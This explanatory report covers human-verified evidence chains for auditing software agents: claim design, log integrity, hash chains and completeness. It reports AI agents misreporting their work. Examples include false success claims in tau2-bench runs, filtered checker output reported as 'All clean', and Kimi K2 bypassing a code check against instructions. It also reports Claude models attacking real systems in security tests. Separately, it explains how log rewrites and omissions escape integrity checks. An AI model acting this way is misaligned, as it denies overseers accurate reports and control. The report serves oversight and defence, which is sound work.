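# Human-verified evidence chains as an assurance method for autonomous software agents

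## What is a human-verified evidence chain?

A human-verified evidence chain is a series of linked records that connects a software agent's actions to a statement about its behaviour. A person has checked each link against its source. The chain is for people who must decide whether to rely on an agent's work without having watched it, such as a developer about to accept a code change or an investigator after an accident.

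An agent here is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It edits files, runs commands, queries databases and sends messages, often for hours without a person stepping in. A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to finish. The run's trajectory is its ordered sequence of reasoning, actions and results, and the transcript is the stored record of that sequence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents that the AI company published in January 2026, treats "transcript" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Both words are useful because a transcript that has gaps or has been altered no longer matches the trajectory. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the agent, passes its actions to the tools and usually writes the log.

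### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

A flight-booking agent may end by telling you that your flight has been booked even if the airline's database has no reservation. Anthropic uses "outcome" to mean whether the reservation actually exists.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed, using tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by models of the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generation, 1,730 failed. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% and 47% of the failed runs ended with a message asserting that the agent had done the job. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, but one such environment is not enough to establish that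 the checking caused the difference. These false assurances occurred in about 6% of all runs, but a customer reading the closing message has no way of knowing whether the task succeeded.

False or unsupported claims are more common in reports on real programming work, partly because such a report makes many separate assertions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with the records of the work behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162, or 37%. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had opted into logging, so the rate may not apply to company code. Few of the cases they describe involve invented work. In one case, the agent did merge the changes, pass 225 tests and push the result, and then reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while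 the requested change was waiting on a branch in the contributor's own copy.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. On these small numbers, an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

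Agents often report their work accurately, at least on short tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent configurations on small coding tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut. Most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. But an accurate report and an inaccurate one can read the same, so a reader needs some other record to tell them apart.

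### A small chain, link by link

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a date-handling fault in a booking program and permits it to edit files in two folders, one for the date code and one for its tests. An hour later the agent reports that the fault is gone and that all 48 date tests pass. The developer wants to establish this claim: "the agent changed only the files it was allowed to change, and the tests it reports really passed". (A claim fit for checking also names its scope and the records that would settle it, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires.)

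The chain begins with the instruction, because without it the reviewer can't tell what the agent was allowed to do. The reviewer needs the text that the agent received, including any later messages. If the developer wrote "fix anything else you find" halfway through, that message expanded the agent's permission and changed the claim the reviewer has to check.

The reviewer next reads the action log, which lists the agent's commands and edits in order, with their results. They look for writes outside the two folders, then for the command that ran the tests and its result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) lists distinctions that are easy to miss here: planned or executed, attempted or succeeded, read or modified, and claimed or actual verification. The full output matters too. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered a code checker's output down to a line ending "No fixes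 applied" and reported "All clean". The "No fixes applied" line can appear alongside error messages, and a later check found a formatting error.

The harness produces the log, so the developer also checks the repository, which stores successive snapshots of the project called commits. Comparing the commits from before and after the run shows every tracked file whose content differs, and the developer can check whether each one is in a permitted folder. This can reveal changes that aren't itemized in the log, since a single logged command, such as an automatic formatter, may rewrite forty files. The comparison misses files that the agent changed and then restored, as well as files outside the repository. The log may show both, so the chain needs the two records together. Ideally, one of them would be an independent record, written by something that neither the agent nor its operating team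 controls. A repository on the team's own server is only partly independent.

The reviewer reruns the tests on a clean copy of the final commit. It must be the final commit because four of the *AgentSWE* reports contained assurances about code that, according to the trajectory, had never run in its final form. The reviewer must also check what the agent did to the tests, since it had permission to edit the test folder, and 48 passes mean little if the agent emptied half the tests. The rerun shows that the tests pass now, and the log shows that they passed when the agent ran them. If the results differ, either a test is unreliable or the record is false.

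Even a perfect match does not rule out the original fault. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program stage by stage, hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own final tests had passed and 47.9% of the time when they had failed. The chain supports only the developer's claim about reported tests.

The last part of the chain is the sign-off, in which a named person records what they checked, against which source and on what date. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance applies a version of this rule. AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution, and the human who submits the code must review it, add the line and take full responsibility.

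### The formal definition

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) express the idea mathematically in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They argue that the harness should not accept an agent's work as complete until the run contains checkable proof of it.

In the paper's notation, a trajectory is a finite sequence of events τ = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ). Each event eᵢ = (kᵢ, tᵢ, pᵢ, hᵢ) consists of a type kᵢ (such as a file write, tool result, commit or human approval), a time tᵢ, a payload pᵢ that holds the content, and a hash hᵢ. The hash is a short fingerprint that depends on the event and the previous hash, which makes later tampering detectable.

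A verifier is a deterministic procedure that takes an event and a property φ. It may consult an external reference, such as the repository, but has no access to the agent's internal state. An event is hard evidence for φ if some verifier can return "accept" or "reject" for that event and φ. Otherwise it is soft evidence, and supports φ only if what the model wrote is correct. Test re-runs, database snapshot comparisons and citation lookups are hard evidence. An agent's closing message is soft evidence, and so is its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, which may not reveal everything that drives the action.

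Each task T has a set of requirements. An evidence chain η is a subsequence of the event sequence τ (some of its events, in their original order) that includes, for every requirement, at least one event giving hard evidence that satisfies it. Under a separate "evidence-gated submission contract", the harness accepts the work only when it can construct such a chain and some verifier has verified every event in it.

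Ng and colleagues illustrate this with a code patch. Their chain has four events: the file write, the command that ran the developer's test suite, the suite's result, and a commit that ties the result to the write. This chain supports the second half of the developer's claim well, but the first half less well because it contains the word "only". No single file write can show that there were no others, and a subsequence may leave out an event that would contradict the claim. The comparison of snapshots supports the first half because it covers all tracked files at once, and a verifier can consult it as an external reference.

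Hard evidence can still be wrong. Ng and colleagues concede that an unreliable test suite will produce wrong verdicts. Evidence is also hard only for a particular property. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test against a mock client in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung at the next attempt. The test was hard evidence that the plugin started with a mock client, but it did not exercise the services that the real program used.

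Ng and colleagues collected 32 public cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system's output presented broken, partial or invented work as correct or complete. For each case, they identified the least evidence that would have stopped someone from accepting the work. Captured logs and citation lookups would have been enough in eight cases each, and a test run in seven. Five needed a person's approval. Ng and colleagues advocate the method and made these judgements in hindsight. Their survey of twelve agent systems is more reliable because it records documented features. Eleven systems captured tool outputs and nine captured file changes, but only two made acceptance depend on such evidence.

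### When the verifier is a person

Every verifier in that definition is software. People are involved only in the "human approval" event, and a program can confirm that the approval exists. "Human-verified evidence chain" has no standard definition, but it describes a different practice, in which people do the verifying. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "auditing", to mean reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, but that term leaves open who checks each link. Readers who find the phrase "human-verified evidence chain" in a safety document therefore need to find out who checked which links, and against what.

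With a person as the verifier, the chain can cover questions that no deterministic procedure can settle, such as whether repairing the date fault justified renaming a function that other parts of the program use. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that handles exact and interpretive claims separately. Software compares exact claims, such as those about a stored amount, with the stored value. A separate checker, which sees only the claim and the cited passage, assesses interpretive claims.

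Human reviewers usually lack that isolation. The formal verifier never relies on the agent's account of itself, whereas a person usually reads the agent's summary first and may then look for evidence to confirm it. Soft evidence can then enter the chain by influencing the reviewer's judgment. Reviewers are also not deterministic. Two of them may disagree about the same link, and a tired reviewer may miss a problem they would have caught that morning. A human verifier's acceptance of an event therefore has an error rate. Anthropic's guide describes human graders as the gold standard for quality, but also as slow and expensive.

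The sign-off also lengthens the chain by adding a record from outside the agent's trajectory. According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), a well-preserved approval can support the claim that the record is unchanged and existed by a certain time. The record cannot establish whether the person understood what they were approving.

### Where the parts come from

Most elements of a human-verified evidence chain are older than AI. Financial auditors have long ranked evidence by reliability, and the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, set out this ranking. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and asking the staff is never enough by itself. Auditors may also repeat a company's procedure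 themselves, which they call reperformance and which corresponds to the test re-run. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, much like the sign-off. The auditor must also keep significant findings that contradict the conclusion, which the formal definition above does not require.

The chain of custody comes from law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes it as a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, the date and time, and the purpose of each transfer. Two US federal rules, in force since December 2017, extend the idea to machine records by letting a qualified person certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches its original. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains that the certificate establishes that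 a text message is authentic. The other side can still object to using the message's content as proof.

The step from records to a claim resembles a safety case. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for over fifty years. Lower claims rest on concrete evidence and support the claims above them. The developer reviews the case first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. A case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers of such long cases may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument.

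## What must a claim say before evidence can settle it?

A reviewer can check every link in an evidence chain and still be unable to settle the claim it supports if that claim is too vague. For example, "a person approves every external email" leaves open whether one approval can cover a batch of ten emails, and whether a click in the agent's own chat window counts. Two careful reviewers could answer those questions differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same files.

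### The four parts of an auditable claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which researchers at the University of Southern California and Arizona State University published in October 2026, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle the claim, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
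4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

Someone has to specify all four before anyone reads a record, because otherwise an operator who finds an awkward email in the log could redefine "external" to exclude it. The writers matter because a reviewer's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of the four parts. If a reviewer discovered that the agent had deleted a customer's file, they couldn't say whether this made the claim false, even with better logs, because the claim names no policy to compare the deletion with.

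The definition adapts a rule from auditing. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial information. Before accepting a job, practitioners must establish that suitable criteria exist and that they can expect to obtain the evidence they need. Suitable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, and vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. Once work has begun, changing the terms requires a reasonable justification, and practitioners may not disregard evidence gathered before the change.

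Filling in all four fields doesn't guarantee a usable claim. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested a related format, a template for recording institutional decisions, on 164 defective versions of three made-up records. The template's automatic check rejected every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope and limits fields were all present but empty. A person has to judge whether the entries are specific enough to use, and a specific entry can still be false.

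### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy, the decision rule in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* has three possible results:

- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action within the scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
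- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The reviewer must then name the missing record.

Here, a claim is "undecidable" if the surviving records cannot settle it, though another record may later do so. This sense of the word is unrelated to undecidability in mathematical logic.

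### The email case

The paper applies this rule to an invented case. A firm's agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails documents to people. An authorization server issues permissions, which the paper calls grants, and logs them. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and computes a hash of each attachment. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", and the paper rewrites this as a claim about March 2026:

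| Part | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | Everything the agent emailed outside the firm with a file attached, from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log |
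| Decision rule | The three verdicts above. The delivery log, if complete for March, shows which emails went out, and the grant log should contain a grant for each. |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. An operator could abuse this by narrowing a claim until it is true but useless. Auditors know this problem. When a job covers only part of a broader subject, the IAASB suggests asking whether that part meets the users' needs and whether more significant parts with worse results have gone unreported. A buyer reading the March claim might reasonably ask about the emails without attachments.

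The paper then gives the auditor five different sets of evidence. In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside law firm. This is useful to know, but a configuration contains no record of any email, so the March claim is undecidable.

State B adds the records of one email, tx-19, sent on 4 March. The authorization server logged a person's approval of grant g-5531 at 10:02:11. The agent's log entry for the email, three seconds later, refers to that grant, and the gateway logged the delivery a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's hash match across all three records, so this email met the policy. The March claim is still undecidable on this evidence, because the auditor has yet to match every other delivery to a grant.

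In state C, the agent sent tx-23 to a press address on 6 March after someone clicked a confirmation in its chat interface. The gateway logged the delivery, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. The server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none for this email. A confirmation in the interface is not a grant, so the email violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim. The user may still have meant to send the email.

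State D concerns tx-31. The agent's log entry includes neither a reference to a grant nor the identifier that would link it to entries in the other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. As with tx-23, the auditor can find no grant, but this time the record of one may have been lost with the log. The verdict for the email is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

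In state E, the agent's log is signed, passes verification, and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. As with tx-23, the server has no grant for the fourth email. However, a person could have used the account to send it, and the claim doesn't cover emails sent by people. The fourth email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected, shows who sent it.

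This evidence contradicts the March claim. The two undecidable emails don't weaken that verdict, because tx-23 is sufficient by itself. But the verdict depends on the server's log being complete. If that log had a gap on 6 March, tx-23 would be in the same position as tx-31, and the whole claim would become undecidable.

### Why one exception is enough

Two proofs in the paper explain these verdicts. They assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its own records but never records one that did not happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when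 the claim is false.

The first result is a lemma about two worlds that have identical records but differ in whether the claim is true. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule uses only the records, so it has to give both worlds the same verdict, but "supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

Suppose an agent sends emails a and b with valid grants. It might also send c without a grant and leave c out of its log. The agent's log would list only a and b in either case, so a reviewer who has only that log can't tell whether the agent sent c. An entry for c in the gateway's log would show that it did.

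The second result is a proposition about exceptions. Suppose the records show an action within the scope of the claim, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period contains no grant covering it. Then "contradicted" is correct in every world that has these records. The action happened in all of those worlds, because the independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. No grant covered the action, because the complete log would contain any such grant, so the claim is false in all of those worlds.

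The assumption that nobody invents entries matters for tx-23 because the agent's own log entry is the evidence that the agent, rather than a person using the account, sent the email. An operator has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, but faulty logging software could attribute a person's email to the agent. An auditor who suspected this would want the gateway's record of the sender here too.

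The March claim is universal because it covers every email of a certain kind. A single authenticated exception refutes such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every relevant action, including evidence that there were no others. If the gateway had logged 400 emails in March, matching 399 of them to grants would not support the claim. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent's log is never trustworthy enough to supply the missing evidence by itself.

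A claim that something happened at least once is easier to support than to refute. One good record can support "the agent ran the date tests", but refuting it takes a complete record with no such run. The developer's claim about the booking program combines this type with a universal claim. "The agent changed only the files it was allowed to change" is universal, so one stray edit refutes it. "The tests it reports really passed" is about a particular event, so one reliable record of that event can support it.

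One objection to the third verdict is that it rewards bad record-keeping, since an operator who loses the right log turns "contradicted" into "undecidable". Reporting the loss separately helps, but the paper leaves open whether missing records should ever count as a violation. Auditing has a stricter rule for restrictions that a client imposes. The IAASB forbids practitioners to accept a job as an assurance engagement if they believe such a restriction will prevent them from reaching a conclusion, unless the law requires them to accept it. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent can be equally strict and treat "undecidable" as a lack of support, but a lack of support isn't enough to accuse the operator of breaking its policy.

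Nobody has yet measured how well reviewers apply the method. The paper proposes a trial, not yet run, in which testers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the reviewers' correct verdicts.

### Five conditions on the records

A well-specified claim can still fail because the records lack what it needs. Nian and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the definition above, set out five dimensions of auditability in April 2026. Each corresponds to a question that an auditor has to answer about an action:

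| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email but omits that a policy check blocked the first version and a person approved the second. |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | A rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals. |
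| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log shows one agent's call but omits that another agent delegated the task to it. |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a trace. |

Any of the five can fail while the other four hold, and a single score can hide a failure. To measure action recoverability, Nian and colleagues therefore calculate both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the average share of necessary details that survive for those actions. A log that lists every database call without its contents scores 100% on the first and close to zero on the second. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of a run's phases may have missed one step or a thousand.

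They also prove a small result about policy checkability. If a rule depends on a field that is absent from every entry that could bear on the rule, then compliance is undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. The proof is almost immediate, since deciding the rule requires all of its fields. A log designer who leaves out one field, such as an email's recipient, can therefore make a whole class of policies uncheckable, and nobody can recover the field afterwards if it left no trace elsewhere.

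The framework doesn't set a required level for each score, and Nian and colleagues haven't demonstrated a complete audit of one system on all five dimensions. The framework also covers only policies that a program can check from recorded fields. This excludes a policy such as "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", because someone has to read the message and judge what a recipient could work out from it. If a human reviewer judges this, the decision rule has to specify how to treat borderline messages.

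### Claims about motives, tendencies and the future

The claims discussed so far are about actions an agent has already taken. People also make claims about why it took them, what it tends to do and what it will do next. Records of past actions are evidence for these claims too, but drawing a conclusion from them requires a further inference, which the chain should show as a separate link.

Motives are difficult to establish because the same action can have several possible motives. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing a conflicting objective, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. If the record would be identical under both explanations, then by the same-records lemma we can't use it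 to decide between them.

An agent's chain of thought is weak evidence of its motive. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what the models had written. When it reran one of the models from points within the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

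Reruns of this type are the main way to investigate a motive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the logic with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Changing the scene might help distinguish the two explanations, which watching the same scene again won't do. If the dog still whines when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

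*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an investigation of this kind. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to add an automatic code check to a project and commit a file, but existing errors in the project blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. The investigators first tested whether the model had misunderstood. It used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, and when they described the situation to it in the third person, it never said to leave the errors alone. Both results suggested that it was unwilling to do the work. They then gave the model a chance to hide its actions by choosing a narrow review, and it was no more likely to do so after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence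 of anything worse, though the model might have recognized the test or found it confusing.

The same post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list can't show how often such explanations are correct. Experiments don't always separate the explanations cleanly either. The UK's AI Security Institute varied the clarity of instructions and the incentives to disobey them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, stronger incentives led to more unsanctioned actions on average, but factors such as clearer instructions had a comparable influence. Smith and colleagues suggest that, for current language models, the evidence may not determine an answer at all.

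A chain can still include such work if it separates the experiment from the interpretation. "In these reruns, with this model version and this altered instruction, the agent used the workaround in N cases" can be an auditable claim. "The agent was avoiding effort" is an inference from several such claims, and a reviewer can accept all of them and still reject it.

Claims about tendencies need inference for another reason. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensities" for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, as distinct from its capabilities. A propensity depends on the conditions in which the agent works, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that evaluations based on past data can go stale when those conditions keep changing. Even a correct test score may be weak evidence about the tendency it is supposed to measure. *Auditable Claims about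 AI Agents* gives an example from its own benchmark, which tests methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task needs. On one of the six data sources, a set of security rules scored 0.961 out of 1, but a method that looked only at the order of the items scored 1.000, so the scores on that source reflected how the dataset was built.

The IAASB tells auditors to expect less objective evidence about the future than about the past. Even if the records had supported the March claim, they would have supported it only for March. Extending the claim to April requires at least two more premises. The first is that the firm was still using the same model, tools and approval step, which an auditor can check by comparing the identifiers in April's run records with the versions in use in March. The second is that April's work was similar enough to March's, which depends on a judgement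 about the agent's tasks as well as on how many runs people have reviewed.

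## Can the record of an agent's actions be trusted?

In the email case, the auditor could rely on the mail gateway's log because the agent's team did not write it. But most of what reviewers read about a run comes from the agent's side, usually the harness. A record has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if it includes every relevant action. Operators usually protect logs with hash chains and signatures, which address integrity but not completeness.

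### A chain of three entries

Suppose the harness in the booking example writes three entries:

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The agent edited the date code | h₁ = H(e₁) |
| e₂ | The date tests ran, and 47 of 48 passed | h₂ = H(e₂, h₁) |
| e₃ | The agent committed the changes | h₃ = H(e₃, h₂) |

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text into a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the text changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Because h₁ is an input to h₂, and h₂ is an input to h₃, h₃ depends on all three entries.

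Suppose somebody changes "47" to "48" in e₂. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets a value that doesn't match the stored h₂. If the editor replaces h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to h₃. Deleting e₂ or swapping it with e₁ also causes a mismatch.

The formula is public, so the editor can get around this by recomputing every hash from e₂ onwards. The rewritten log then passes every check. A digital signature prevents outsiders from doing this, but not whoever holds the signing key, often the operator.

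A checkpoint held by another party exposes a full rewrite. If a client of the developer received h₃ on the day of the run, the client can later compare it with the hash of the third entry in the log, which will differ if the log was rewritten. The client needs to keep only those 32 bytes until there is a dispute. But the checkpoint has to leave the operator's control before the rewrite, and it doesn't protect entries that the harness adds after the third.

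Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these protections on simulated logs of 10,000 events, tampering with them at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final event because no later entry contained that event's hash. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of a log to show to different people. The full system, which posted a checkpoint to a public blockchain after every 100 events, exposed all the edits, deletions and forks.

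More frequent checkpoints leave less of the recent history open to rewriting, but they cost more. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that these checkpoints would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Parties who can agree in advance on a neutral timestamping service may find that simpler and cheaper.

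### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Suppose the booking agent also edited a payment file outside its two permitted folders, and the harness never logged the edit. The three entries are unchanged, so their hashes and the client's checkpoint still match. But the claim that the agent changed only permitted files is false.

Two corollaries in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* make this precise. They build on the same-records lemma and keep its assumptions.

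The coverage corollary applies when, whatever really happened, one more violation could have happened without changing any independent record. A sound decision rule can then never return "supported", even if the claim is true. The audited party could leave the extra violation out of its log, so the records would be the same with or without it. By the lemma, the rule must then return "undecidable".

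Under the same condition, no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint of the audited party's entries can justify "supported" (the integrity corollary). The omitted action was never an entry, so the signed entries and the checkpoint are identical in both histories and verify in both.

Comparing repository snapshots could supply the missing evidence for the payment file. But an independent record is not always enough, because an agent may have a route to the outside world that the record doesn't cover. The strongest arrangement is a gateway that every relevant action must pass through.

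Numbering the entries helps only a little. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in October 2026, requires the operator to number its signed records and an independent custodian to reject any record with the wrong number. A gap in the numbers then means that a numbered record is missing. The draft counts such gaps as evidence of suppression even when an attacker controls the software that captures the actions, but an action that never received a number leaves no gap.

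Omissions can also be accidental. A chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out, and such losses are most likely when a system is under stress. The component that allows or refuses an agent's actions depends on a database, a cache and a network, any of which can fail. Some published designs let an action go ahead without waiting for its record, or even when logging has failed. A system can instead fail closed, blocking the action until its record exists. This protects completeness, but a logging outage then stops the agent from working.

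### What happened when a harness wrote a false log

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness's own hash chain would expose a false record. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the record after aider wrote it.

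A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so a separate program outside the harness kept a ledger of both. It logged every request to the model and every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's record exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions.

The ledger's success is more informative than the hash chain's failure, which follows from how hash chains work. The test was easy because the researchers had planted the falsehoods and used a single harness. But it included invented entries, which the two corollaries assume the audited party never makes.

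The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, model output was missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Those records contained nothing false and appeared complete. Overall, the researchers found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all from SWE-agent.

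Few developers could run such a comparison with the tools they have. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had just an append-only log written by the framework itself. An AI model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, but no person checked this particular finding.

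Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. The researchers made one alteration to each of 115 records, and twenty volunteers read the altered and original copies, with three judging each copy. By majority vote, they identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The alterations were designed to be subtle. A strong model that saw both versions side by side did no better than chance at picking out the altered one. People might do better at spotting cruder changes.

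AI readers also overestimated how well the record supported their answers. The three models had to quote their evidence and label which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. They overstated the share of such quotations by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

### Matching two records in both directions

Auditors distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event was recorded. To test occurrence, the reviewer checks each entry in the agent's log against the independent record. An entry with no counterpart there may be invented or altered. To test completeness, the reviewer checks each entry in the independent record against the agent's log, where a missing counterpart is an omission. A reviewer who made only the first check would have accepted the signed log that listed three of the gateway's four emails.

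Both records need enough detail to be matched reliably. The log entry for tx-31 lacked a shared identifier, and without one a reviewer could match an entry to the wrong email.

An auditor usually receives one record and has no clean copy to compare it with. Dai and colleagues tested this situation with 115 altered records from runs driven by a DeepSeek model, and the two comparisons detected 109 of the alterations. False alarms were harder to measure because a harness legitimately writes some text itself, such as diagnostic messages, and the rules have to exempt it. The comparisons flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when the rules included only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and one when the researchers added exemptions after reading the records.

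To remove that doubt, the researchers fixed every rule before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparisons exposed 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented or altered text in the 84 clean records. They also flagged omissions in 15 of the clean records, but these were real gaps that SWE-agent had left. The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add inventions that the check would miss. It found one weakness, which they fixed with one line of code, and all 50 of its later attempts failed.

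These runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the error rates may not carry over to agents that work for hours. The ledger's log of model traffic can also fail to reveal a false record. In another experiment, the harness gave the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its own record, so the record matched the log. The other half of the ledger had recorded the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs that contained one. An outside record of what the model read is therefore weaker evidence than an outside record of what the computer did.

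The operator could still rewrite a ledger that it controls. The model provider's stored copies of the calls offer a partial check, and in the GPT-5.5 runs all 708 matched the ledger exactly. But the provider has no record of the processes and files on the operator's machine.

Software can do the matching, but a person has to decide whether each unmatched entry is a formatting quirk, a fault like SWE-agent's or an attempt to hide something. Giving reviewers the ledger as extra reading may achieve little. In the main set of runs, it changed how often the AI readers correctly identified the software fault by two percentage points or less, though the researchers did not ask them to use it to look for alterations.

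### One missing record in a chain of agents

Agents often pass tasks to other agents, and each handover is a place where a record can be missing. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a paper from March 2026, measures the effect with "chain auditability depth". Take a path v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ that starts with a person or organization, v₀, and continues through n agents. The depth of the path is

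CAD(vₙ) = min { j ≥ 1 : the record of the handover from vⱼ₋₁ to vⱼ is missing },

or n if no record is missing.

Suppose a manager asks agent A to refund a customer. A passes the task to B, B to C, and C to D, which makes the payment. If the record of A's message to B is missing, the depth is 2. Even with intact records of the later handovers, the reviewer can't trace what B, C and D did, including the payment, back to the manager's request, because nobody can establish what B received. Without that input, the reviewer also can't do a replay, which means running B's model again on the same input and comparing the results.

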